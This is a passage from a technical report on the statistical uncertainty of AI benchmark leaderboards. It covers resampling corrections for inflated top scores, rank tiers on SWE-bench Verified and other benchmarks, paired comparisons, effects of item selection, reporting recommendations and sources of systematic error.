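Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from the same resamples. In each resample, they find the model that came first and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score in the resample. The difference shows how much luck helped it to win that resample. They average these differences over all *B* resamples and rescale the result. For any rank *k*, the correction is

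$$\hat b(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \frac{1}{B}\sum_{r=1}^{B}\left(\text{resample score} - \text{full score}\right)_{\text{model at rank } k \text{ in resample } r}$$

The square root is needed because scores on fewer items are noisier. With 268 items out of 500, the noise is about 1.37 times as large as on the full benchmark, and multiplying by 0.73 undoes this. If the winners of the resamples score 1.5 points higher on average than they do on the full benchmark, the correction is 1.1 points.

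Each rank has its own correction, which is subtracted from the score of whichever model holds that rank. Models tied for first each get the average of the corrections for the places they occupy. The models keep their original order, even if the corrected scores would suggest a different one. The correction therefore gives a better estimate of how the leader would score on new items, but it does not help decide which model should lead.

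### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on real results from 14 benchmarks. They randomly split each benchmark's items in half, ranked the models on one half, and compared the top model's score there with its score on the other half. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. The average error at rank 1 was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. At ranks 2 to 5, the correction reduced the error by 47% to 55%. Scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on all of it, so the inflation on a full benchmark would be smaller, by a factor of about 1.4 if the leaders are tied.

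The correction's effect varied by benchmark. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, a collection of language-model tests, each half had only 25 items, and the correction reduced the error from 7.8 points to 3.2. On two of the 14 benchmarks, it increased the error at rank 1. Both had a clear leader, so there was little inflation to remove. One was the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer service agents, where an overstatement of 0.22 points became an understatement of 0.41.

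They also ran a simulation with known true scores, using 173 models and 472 items with difficulties modelled on those in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the results for the top-ranked model over 100 simulated benchmarks.

| Method | Average overstatement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
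| Splitting the items in half | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The typical error is the root mean square error, which includes both random error and bias. Empirical Bayes, which pulls every score towards the average of all the models, made little difference here. Splitting the items removed almost all of the bias, but its corrections varied more between benchmarks. The advantage over the ordinary bootstrap is real but small. Even after the best correction, the winner's score was typically off by about 1.5 points, because the correction removes the average inflation but not the luck in a particular benchmark.

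Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can leave some bias or overcorrect when the true gaps are about as large as the noise. In their two-model simulation with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5%, it reduced the winner's inflation from 1.23 points to 0.22. With true scores of 50% and 60%, the actual inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18 points, or 0.82 with resamples of 41 items.

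They also simulated leaderboards of up to 100 models to see how the resample size *m* affects accuracy at all ranks. When 100 models were all tied, the default *m* gave a typical error about 50% larger than the best *m* did. When the models were closely spaced but not tied, the default and much smaller resamples were all within 8% of the best. When the models were widely spaced, larger resamples did better, but the default was within 5% of the best. The default is therefore a reasonable compromise for an ordinary leaderboard. A leader that comes first in nearly every resample probably needs no correction.

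## How much of the order survives on real leaderboards

On the crowded leaderboards that researchers have analysed so far, the data are enough to separate strong models from weak ones but usually not to rank the top several. In the widest survey, Xu and colleagues applied their resampling method to public item-level results from 14 benchmarks.

### SWE-bench Verified

The main case is SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 programming tasks and 173 entries in a snapshot from 27 February 2026. An entry is a model together with the agent software that runs it, so one model can appear several times. Two entries built on Claude 4.5 Opus tied for first at 79.2%. The next two scored 78.8% and 77.4%, and three more tied for fifth at 76.8%.

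The top three entries ranked first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the resamples. The 80% rank intervals of the top two both run from 1 to 6, and the fourth entry's runs from 2 to 13. The top tier has 13 entries at the 80% level, and it grows as the intervals widen, to 15 entries at 90%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. The whole leaderboard has 15 tiers at the 80% level, so it supports only a coarse order, not 173 separate ranks.

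A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between two unrelated entries scoring near 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A gap must therefore be at least about 3.6 points, or 18 tasks, to be significant, but only 12 tasks separate the first entry from the seventh.

Xu and colleagues give two figures for how much luck inflated the top score. Their main results subtract 0.90 points from each of the two tied leaders, while their robustness checks report 1.12 points for first place alone. The 0.90 is the average of the corrections for first place (1.12) and second place (about 0.68), and it is the appropriate correction for the tied entries. SWE-bench Multimodal has a similar pair of figures, 0.63 and 0.94, presumably for the same reason. The paper uses the 1.12 figure to estimate that a benchmark like this would need about 2,500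 tasks to bring the inflation at first place down to half a point.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points, which on 500 tasks means at most four extra tasks solved. Comparing the increases with 0.90 points is a useful warning, but it doesn't test whether each new entry was better than the old one. The previous record was probably inflated too, and only a paired comparison of the two entries could settle their order. A lead of 1 point is also too small for a confident claim, since it is little more than half a standard error for unrelated entries, although the paper suggests that a lead of more than 0.90 points is enough. Many small increases can still add up to a clear improvement over a year, even if hardly any of them is established individually.

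When the audit's analysis keeps tasks from the same repository together, the top tier shrinks from 13 entries to 4, although allowing for related tasks usually makes a ranking less certain. This is probably because the standard analysis draws only 268 tasks at a time, while the clustered analysis uses the smaller noise of all 500. That difference would tend to produce smaller tiers even if clustering had no effect. The clustered analysis also rests on only 12 repositories, and Xu and colleagues treat it as a stress test. Holding the mix of repositories fixed instead leaves 12 entries in the top tier.

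### The rest of the audit

The other benchmarks in the audit include four more versions of SWE-bench, three customer service tests from Tau2-Bench, and parts of LiveBench. An AI judge scores the answers in AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench.

| Benchmark | Snapshot | Items | Entries | Top score | Correction | Top tier, 80% level | Top tier, 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Feb 2026 | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 | 24 |
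| SWE-bench Bash-only | Feb 2026 | 500 | 41 | 76.8% | 1.09 | 6 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Feb 2026 | 510 | 12 | 36.5% | 0.63 | 5 | 8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Feb 2026 | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 | 12 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Mar 2026 | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.87 | 4 | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline | Apr 2026 | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 | 7 |
| Tau2 Retail | Apr 2026 | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 | 6 |
| Tau2 Telecom | Apr 2026 | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 | 3 |
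| AlpacaEval 2 | Aug 2025 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.54 | 3 | 4 |
| WildBench | Aug 2024 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.10 | 2 | 3 |
| LiveBench, pooled | Apr 2025 | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | Apr 2025 | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 1.11 | 2 | 5 |
| LiveBench Language | Apr 2025 | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 1.90 | 4 | 7 |
| LiveBench Instructions | Apr 2025 | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 | 30 |

At the 80% level, 12 of the 14 benchmarks have several entries in the top tier, and at the 95% level 13 do. The correction to the top score exceeds 1 point on seven benchmarks and is largest on the two with only 50 items.

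The 14 benchmarks overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. Five are versions of SWE-bench, and the pooled LiveBench row combines the items of the three rows below it. The AlpacaEval and LiveBench scores also differ from those leaderboards' headline scores. The AlpacaEval score is the raw rate at which a judge prefers the model's answers, without the official adjustment for length, and the LiveBench score covers only a subset of LiveBench's tasks.

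### Pairs of neighbouring models

In a May 2026 analysis, Kotawala compared every pair of five openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, for a total of 40 comparisons. Of these, 11 had a resolution ratio below 1, so they were unresolved by his criterion, which is stricter than the usual 5% significance test.

| Gap | Pairs | Unresolved | Unresolved after Bonferroni |
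|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The overall share of 28% is weak evidence about a typical leaderboard, because it depends on which models are compared, and more than half of these pairs were over 5 points apart. The breakdown by gap is more useful, at least for benchmarks of roughly this size.

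He then compared each adjacent pair among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, from the leaderboard's second version. Even with 12,032 items, four of the nine pairs were unresolved, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.86 points. The 0.86-point gap has a p-value of 0.007, so an ordinary test at the 5% level would leave only three pairs unresolved.

Treating MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters raises the count to six of nine. One of the two added pairs is calme-2.4-rys-78b and Reflection-70B, which are 6.6 points apart. If the items were unrelated, about 430 would be enough to detect that gap, but the lead is concentrated in certain subjects, so the clustered calculation gives about 13,600. This pair only just misses the target, and its lead would still be significant at the 5% level. The other added pair, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, misses the target by more, since detecting its 1.9-point gap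 would take about 39,000 items.

Fourteen is a small number of clusters, so Kotawala checked how much the count depends on them. In 1,000 resamples of the subjects, the count was five in 45% of cases and six in 55%. Leaving out one subject at a time also gave five or six, while assigning questions to clusters at random returned the count to four. The relevant count is four if the ranking is meant to apply to more questions on the same 14 subjects, and six if it is meant to apply to general knowledge beyond them.

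### Results with models from 2026

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, introduced KINA, a benchmark of 899 multiple-choice items from 261 disciplines. They tested 42 models in June 2026, averaging four answers per item. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 53.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 49.9% and GPT-5.4 with 48.5%. Below these three, nine models scored between 38% and 45%, each less than 2 points from the next.

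Jin and colleagues state that KINA cannot resolve gaps below roughly 2 points, but their own stability check suggests that the limit is higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 points, kept first place in 94% of subsamples containing half the items, 98% of those containing 70%, and all of those containing 90%. The 90% subsamples are weak evidence of stability because they share most of their items with the full benchmark, so the half-size ones are more informative. If the researchers drew the half-size subsamples without replacement, the gap varies across them about as much as in an ordinary bootstrap. Keeping first place 94% of the time with a 3.3-point lead then implies a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap would have to be nearly 4 points to be significant. If they drew the items with replacement, the same reasoning gives nearly 3 points. Gemini's lead is therefore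 close to the smallest gap that KINA can resolve.

Kotawala also ran a small test of commercially hosted models on 8 May 2026, using 3,000 items from MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 form three pairs of neighbours, and all were resolved except Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were 2.8 points apart. He dropped every item on which any model returned an error, which left only 1,350. This could have changed the scores as well as the precision if errors were more common on certain kinds of item.

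Rankings in research competitions can be just as uncertain. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which systems from 27 teams had to find and classify unsupported statements in image descriptions. The test set had about 1,200 items in each of four languages. The organisers resampled it 25,000 times and ranked the systems each time. On the measure that requires classifying the errors correctly, the English leader's 95% rank interval ran from 1 to 10, and the Chinese leader's from 1 to 7.

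Vázquez and colleagues suggest that chance matters more in English because the systems scored lowest there. Another possible reason is that more teams competed in English, including seven that entered no other language. These rank intervals come from the ordinary bootstrap, so they may be too short where systems are nearly tied.

### Leaderboards with a clear leader or a clear order

Tau2 Telecom has a single model in its top tier at the 80% level. It scores 98.2% on 114 tasks and comes first in 94.3% of resamples. A second model joins the tier at the 90% level and a third at 95%. When Xu and colleagues resampled tasks in groups by issue type, the leader came first in 75.5% of resamples, though there are only three types. The leader on the pooled LiveBench items is more secure, coming first in 99.0% of resamples and staying alone in its tier at the 95% level.

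*What Proves You Wrong* ranks models on research proposals, using comparisons decided by an AI judge. The order stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples, but it includes only four models, and they differ a great deal. GPT-5.2 won 424 comparisons and lost 49, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 347 and lost 119, GLM-5 won 118 and lost 343, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won 61 and lost 439.

Those counts leave out 250 of the 1,200 comparisons, in which the judge declared a tie or changed its verdict when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. Scoring these as ties does not change the ranking. But the 250 include 72 of the 200 comparisons between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 won the rest 90 to 38, so if all 72 had gone to Claude, Claude would have won 110 to 90. GLM-5's advantage over DeepSeek-V3.2 could reverse in the same way.

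A second AI judge reproduced the full order. Three people who labelled 90 of the comparisons gave GPT-5.2 a win rate of 80.5% and Claude 77.5%, against 23.3% for GLM-5 and 21.4% for DeepSeek. These results strongly support the division into two strong and two weak models, but the order within each pair is less certain than 10,000 identical rankings suggest.

### Why the top is crowded on some leaderboards and not others

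The main reason is the size of the gaps relative to the noise, which depends on the number of items. Xu and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest of the top ten scores on each benchmark (or of all the scores, if there were fewer than ten), in standard errors of a single score. The spread ranged from 0.6 to 14.3 standard errors, and on six of the 14 benchmarks it was at most 3. Ten equally good models would show a spread of about 3 from luck alone. This measure somewhat understates the real differences, because it doesn't account for models' tendency to succeed on the same items. Even so, there is little evidence for an order among the leaders on those six benchmarks.

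Even a benchmark with many items may have no clear winner if the top scores are close enough. WildBench has 988 items and an estimated inflation of only 0.1 points, yet two models share its top tier. The pooled LiveBench set has only 318 items, but its leader is very secure.

The number of entries matters because more entries usually leave smaller gaps between scores. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Bash-only both have 500 tasks, but Verified has 173 entries with 13 in the top tier, while Bash-only has 41 entries with 6 in the top tier. But the size of the top tier depends on how many entries score near the top, and AlpacaEval 2 has only three in its top tier out of 208 entries.

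Similar models fill a leaderboard with small gaps, though they also make each gap easier to measure. Three of the top seven entries on SWE-bench Verified run Claude 4.5 Opus. On MMLU-Pro, two pairs of neighbours show how different nearly equal scores can be:

| Pair | Gap | Items on which they disagree | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b | 0.10 | 52 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
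| Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B | 0.08 | 2,888 | −0.8 to 1.0 |

The first two models give almost the same results on every item, so their order hardly matters. The other two have nearly equal totals but often succeed on different items, so someone with a particular use might have good reason to prefer one of them.

Lower noise near the maximum score helps explain why Tau2 Telecom has a single leader and Tau2 Retail does not, although both have 114 tasks and seven models. By Wang's rule, the standard error of a gap is about 1.2 points near Telecom's top score and 3.4 near Retail's. But the Telecom leader's score is equivalent to solving 112 of the 114 tasks. A model that solved all 114 would gain only two tasks, and an exact McNemar test on a 2–0 split gives p = 0.5.

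Items on which every model gets the same result cannot help rank the models. SWE-bench Verified had 28 such tasks out of 500, so only the other 472 could help.

### When the choice of items changes

The results above all concern new items of the same kind. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied what happens to close pairs when the kind of item changes. DIF, or differential item functioning, is a term from educational testing that describes when an item favours one group over another of the same overall ability. Here the groups are the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi model families.

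Their September 2026 study used public results for open models on five benchmarks, with 204 to 673 models in each ranking. They split the models into two halves by publisher. In one half, they looked for items that favoured particular model families, after adjusting for the models' abilities. They kept the 50% of items with the least favouritism and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty. They used these items to rank the other half of the models, so no model's own results influenced which items counted in its score. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

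The overall ranking barely changed. Its Kendall correlation with the ranking on all items, where 1 means an identical order, was between 0.90 and 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families switched places. Pairs that had been within 1 point of each other switched far more often. For comparison, the table gives the typical result for 1,000 random selections of the same length and mix.

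| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed with low-favouritism items | Reversed with random items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, the original order of two models with close scores predicted their new order hardly better than chance. The two rankings can still be highly correlated, because most pairs of models are far apart and keep their order.

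WinoGrande shows no extra reversals, but about a third of its close pairs reverse whichever selection is used. It has only 1,267 items, the fewest of the five benchmarks, and half of them are too few to order models that score within 1 point of each other. Even the random figures understate how often a new benchmark would reverse such pairs, because every random selection comes from the items that produced the original order.

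This study found ranking reversals that a paired bootstrap cannot detect, because each resample keeps roughly the original mix of items. HellaSwag is the clearest example. It has 10,042 items, and the gap between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B had a standard error of only about 0.23 points, so a gap of 0.9 points would be highly significant for a pair like that. Yet 30.9% of HellaSwag's close pairs reversed when the items favoured particular model families less.

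Selecting items in this way disturbs close rankings within families as well as between them. On the four affected benchmarks, Zheng and Yang found about 10 points more reversals among close pairs from the same family than with random items, and a further 7 to 18 points among pairs from different families. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. A different statistical adjustment for ability reduced the excess on those four benchmarks to between 7.5 and 23.1 points, so its existence is better established than its exact size. The reduced set of items is not necessarily a fairer test, since an item may favour a family because that family is better at something the benchmark is meant to measure.

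The SHROOM-Visions organisers found a similar pattern without selecting items by model family. Their test set contained human-written errors, randomly sampled model outputs, and outputs preselected by an AI judge. On the measure that includes classification, the rankings on the human-written items and the random outputs had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 in Italian, but only 0.58 in Chinese. (Spearman correlations are usually higher than Kendall's for the same rankings.) Chinese also had the shortest rank intervals for the leading systems, so a ranking can be fairly stable under resampling and still depend heavily on how the organisers collected the items.

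## Reporting a ranking and acting on a tie

Two scores alone do not show whether the data support ranking one model above the other. Item-level scores, with a code for each item and another for its cluster, are therefore the most useful thing a leaderboard can publish. The codes need not reveal the questions, so outsiders can run a paired test even when the benchmark's items are private.

A short note under the leaderboard can give the rest:

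- how many items and clusters the benchmark has
- how many times each model answered each item, and how the leaderboard scores refusals and failed runs
- the most important gaps, such as the leader's lead over each close rival, with their paired standard errors
- whether the stated error rate applies to one pair, to one model's rank or to the whole table
- the rule that sorts models into tiers

For the paired gaps, Miller suggests a separate table next to the main results. He fills it in for his two invented models:

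| Benchmark | Model | Baseline | Gap (standard error) | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Galleon | Dreadnought | +2.5 (0.7) | 1.2 to 3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | Galleon | Dreadnought | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to 1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | Galleon | Dreadnought | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to 0.7 | 0.37 |

The last column is the correlation *r* between the two models' item scores. With it, a reader can work out the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

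$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

(On a benchmark with clusters, *r* has to be the correlation between cluster totals.) We can also use the formula to check the table. With Miller's separate standard errors, it reproduces his figures for MATH and MGSM. For HumanEval, the standard errors are 3.2 and 3.0 points, and the formula gives 2.6 instead of the printed 2.1. The numbers are fictional and the interval includes zero either way, but readers couldn't catch this kind of error if the table showed only the gap.

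### From bare ranks to tiers

The first three columns below show the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in February 2026. The other three come from the analysis by Xu and colleagues.

| Rank | Entry | Score | Score corrected for luck | 80% rank interval | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | live-SWE + Claude 4.5 Opus (medium) | 79.2% | 78.3% | [1,6] | 1 |
| 1 | Sonar + Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | [1,6] | 1 |
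| 3 | TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | [1,7] | 1 |
| 4 | live-SWE + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | [2,13] | 1 |
| 5 | Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 76.2% | [3,15] | 1 |
| 5 | EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | [3,15] | 1 |
| 5 | mini-SWE-agent + Claude 4.5 Opus (high) | 76.8% | 76.2% | [3,16] | 1 |

A suitable note for this table would be:

> The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 repositories. Each interval covers the middle 80% of an entry's ranks in 5,000 resamples of 268 tasks. The intervals do not account for variation between runs or control the error rate for the whole table. Tier 1 has 13 entries, whose intervals all include rank 6.

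The rows can stay in order of score, because the scores still carry some information about which entry is better.

### How leaderboards report uncertainty in late 2026

Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, ranks models by users' votes between two answers. Each prompt goes to only two models, so there is no shared set of items on which to pair them all. The leaderboard instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

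$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The vote is then the natural unit to resample. Arena's older code drew votes with replacement and refitted the strengths to each resample. The current code, which LMArena has released, calculates the intervals with a formula instead.

Arena prints a "rank spread" next to each model's rank. The best rank in the spread is 1 plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above this model's interval. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of this model's interval. Two independent intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the gap between the scores is 2.77 standard errors of the difference. The simultaneous bootstrap required a gap of about 3.5 for 20 models, so on a long leaderboard the spreads are not guaranteed to all contain the true ranks at once.

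Arena also treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. But two models can share a possible rank even though one is clearly better, as X and Z do in the five-model example.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions, repeats and weight for each of the nine tests in its Intelligence Index (version 5.0.1). Four tests with 132, 70, 66 and 40 questions make up half of the index, while the largest, with 3,000, makes up 15%. If two unrelated models score near 50% on every test and answer each question once, a rough estimate using Wang's rule of thumb gives their gap on the index a standard error of about 1.5 points. Nearly all of it comes from the four small tests. Artificial Analysis runs those three to five times, which might lower the standard error to about 1 point. A lead would then have to be at least 2 to 3 points to be significant.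 This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, an office-work test with 15% of the weight, whose scores come from head-to-head ratings. Artificial Analysis shows 95% intervals on its image and video leaderboards, which rank models by votes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its main chart shows one standard error on each side of the score. Epoch calls this a confidence interval, but it is only about half as wide as a 95% interval. Epoch is more open than most about the underlying data, and for several benchmarks anyone can look up every question, answer and score after solving a puzzle that keeps out bots that might collect the items for training. The data for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, include columns for lower and upper limits.

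SWE-bench makes task-level outcomes public, which made the tiers in the table above possible.

Developers' own charts are often harder to interpret. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Anthropic described some of its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" and gave no confidence level. Taken literally, this means resampling only the answers to a fixed set of problems, so the bars would include prediction noise but not data noise. Arawjo found clearly labelled 95% intervals only from METR.

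### What official guidance recommends

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on running benchmarks. One of its three parts covers how to analyse and report results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Arawjo observes that NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute both want evaluators to report confidence intervals, but that such guidelines often do not specify which method to use.

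Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, Canada and the European Union, built on the NIST draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They recommend using a power analysis to choose the number of items, running each item several times, and reporting a standard error or interval with each result. They also recommend keeping full logs and recording the model version, the provider and the settings.

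The network also recommends tuning prompts on one set of items and reporting scores on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final score, but it says that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more, so a large benchmark can reserve a much bigger share. Separating the items stops tuning from inflating the score, but scoring fewer items makes close comparisons much harder. In the running example, reserving 100 of the 500 items would raise the minimum detectable difference from 4.8 points to about 11.

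*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. ISED notes that if another model answers 87 correctly, the intervals overlap and there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better.

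That conclusion is right for 100 questions. Even if the second model solved everything the first did plus four more, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125. With the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the intervals would still overlap slightly, but even an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.01.

### Choosing a model when the order is unresolved

A buyer who has to pick a model today gains nothing by insisting on a significant difference. In the running example, A's 3-point lead over B is not significant, but if the models cost the same and nothing else favours B, choosing A is still a better bet than choosing B or tossing a coin.

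The risk of choosing A is also small. Suppose the buyer, before seeing the scores, expected the true gap to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Combining this with the observed lead gives an expected true lead of about 1.7 points and a 90% chance that A is better. If A is worse, it is probably only slightly worse. On average, choosing A loses about 0.06 points of accuracy compared with always choosing the better model.

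If A and B are statistically tied, the data do not establish a developer's claim that A is better than B. To claim that A is the best model on the leaderboard, the developer needs a statistically significant lead over every other model.

The top scorer is the best guess for the best model only if the scores are about equally precise. They usually are when every model answers the same items. On Arena, models have different numbers of votes, and a new model may lead because of a few lucky early votes. An older model just below it, with many more votes, can then be the better choice. This is a reason for some caution about Arena's description of its raw ranking as the current best estimate of the true one.

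When two models' scores are too close to order, the choice between them often depends on price. Suppose A costs 50 cents per task and B costs 20 cents, and a company has to pay for some staff time whenever a task fails. A is worth the extra 30 cents if its true lead in success rate, multiplied by the staff cost of a failure, is more than 30 cents.

| Cost of a failed task | Lead that A needs | Choice |
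|---|---|---|
| $3 | 10 points | B, because the interval for A's lead ends at 6.4 points |
| $15 | 2 points | Unclear |
| $100 | 0.3 points | A, because its expected lead is larger |

The lead that A needs is the company's margin of indifference. In the first and last rows, more benchmark items would probably not change the decision. In the middle row they could, but the company would learn most by testing both models on its own tasks. Suppose it runs them on 1,000 past tasks, and A alone solves 120 while B alone solves 60. A's lead is then 6.0 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 8.6, so A is worth its price. If the tasks have short answers, staff need to grade only those on which the models' answers differ, because identical answers cannot affect the gap.

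Arawjo's evalstats software can do a similar analysis for several models. It resamples the scores together with a second measure, such as cost or response time. It then reports which models are worth considering, which ones another model beats on both measures, and which are too uncertain to classify.

### Errors that resampling items cannot detect

The bootstrap takes the item-level scores as given. If something has distorted a model's scores across the benchmark, every resample includes the distortion, so the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

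One such distortion comes from test items that leaked into the training data. Epoch warns that this may affect MATH Level 5, the hardest part of MATH, because developers have trained many models on mathematical material that may overlap with it. ISED proposes keeping some items private and comparing a model's scores on the private and public parts. For a model that scores about 79% with 400 public items and 100 private ones, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a drop of less than 9 points would not be significant. ISED also argues for withholding a large proportion of the items, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen.

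Wrong answer keys and faulty grading have the same effect. In October 2026, Arena corrected a score for how well AI agents recover from failed computer commands. The old rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. Arena replaced the rules with an AI judge and also changed how it turns failures into a score. Many models shifted as a result, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer AI graders in August, most models moved by less than a point on its index, but one gained 2.7 points.

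A strict answer format can distort a score. Epoch found that Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would give 25%, because the model often failed to put its answer in the required form. Resampling the questions would give scores centered on 15% without revealing the cause, which can be found only by reading the answers. The statistical model that Keller and colleagues fit to all the answers can help find faulty questions, because its estimates of each question's difficulty show which ones to inspect first.

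Differences in prompts, settings or tools can also change a score by more than the sampling error. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points, and Epoch attributes the discrepancy to different settings. On SWE-bench Verified, the three Claude 4.5 Opus entries in the table above use different agent software and score from 76.8% to 79.2%. A paired test could show whether one entry is better than another, but not how much of the gap is due to the model.

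Finally, developers can submit many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Arena. It also noted that submitting the same model twice could give different scores. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores in one example, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping intervals and so differed by no more than expected noise.

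That reply is correct about the two scores, but such noise lets developers raise their scores through selective reporting. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions, each with a 95% interval of 25 points either way, the best of them will score about 20 points too high on average. The published version's interval does not include this inflation, because it is calculated without regard to the nine versions the developer dropped. A leaderboard can remove the inflation by scoring the released version only on votes collected after the private test.
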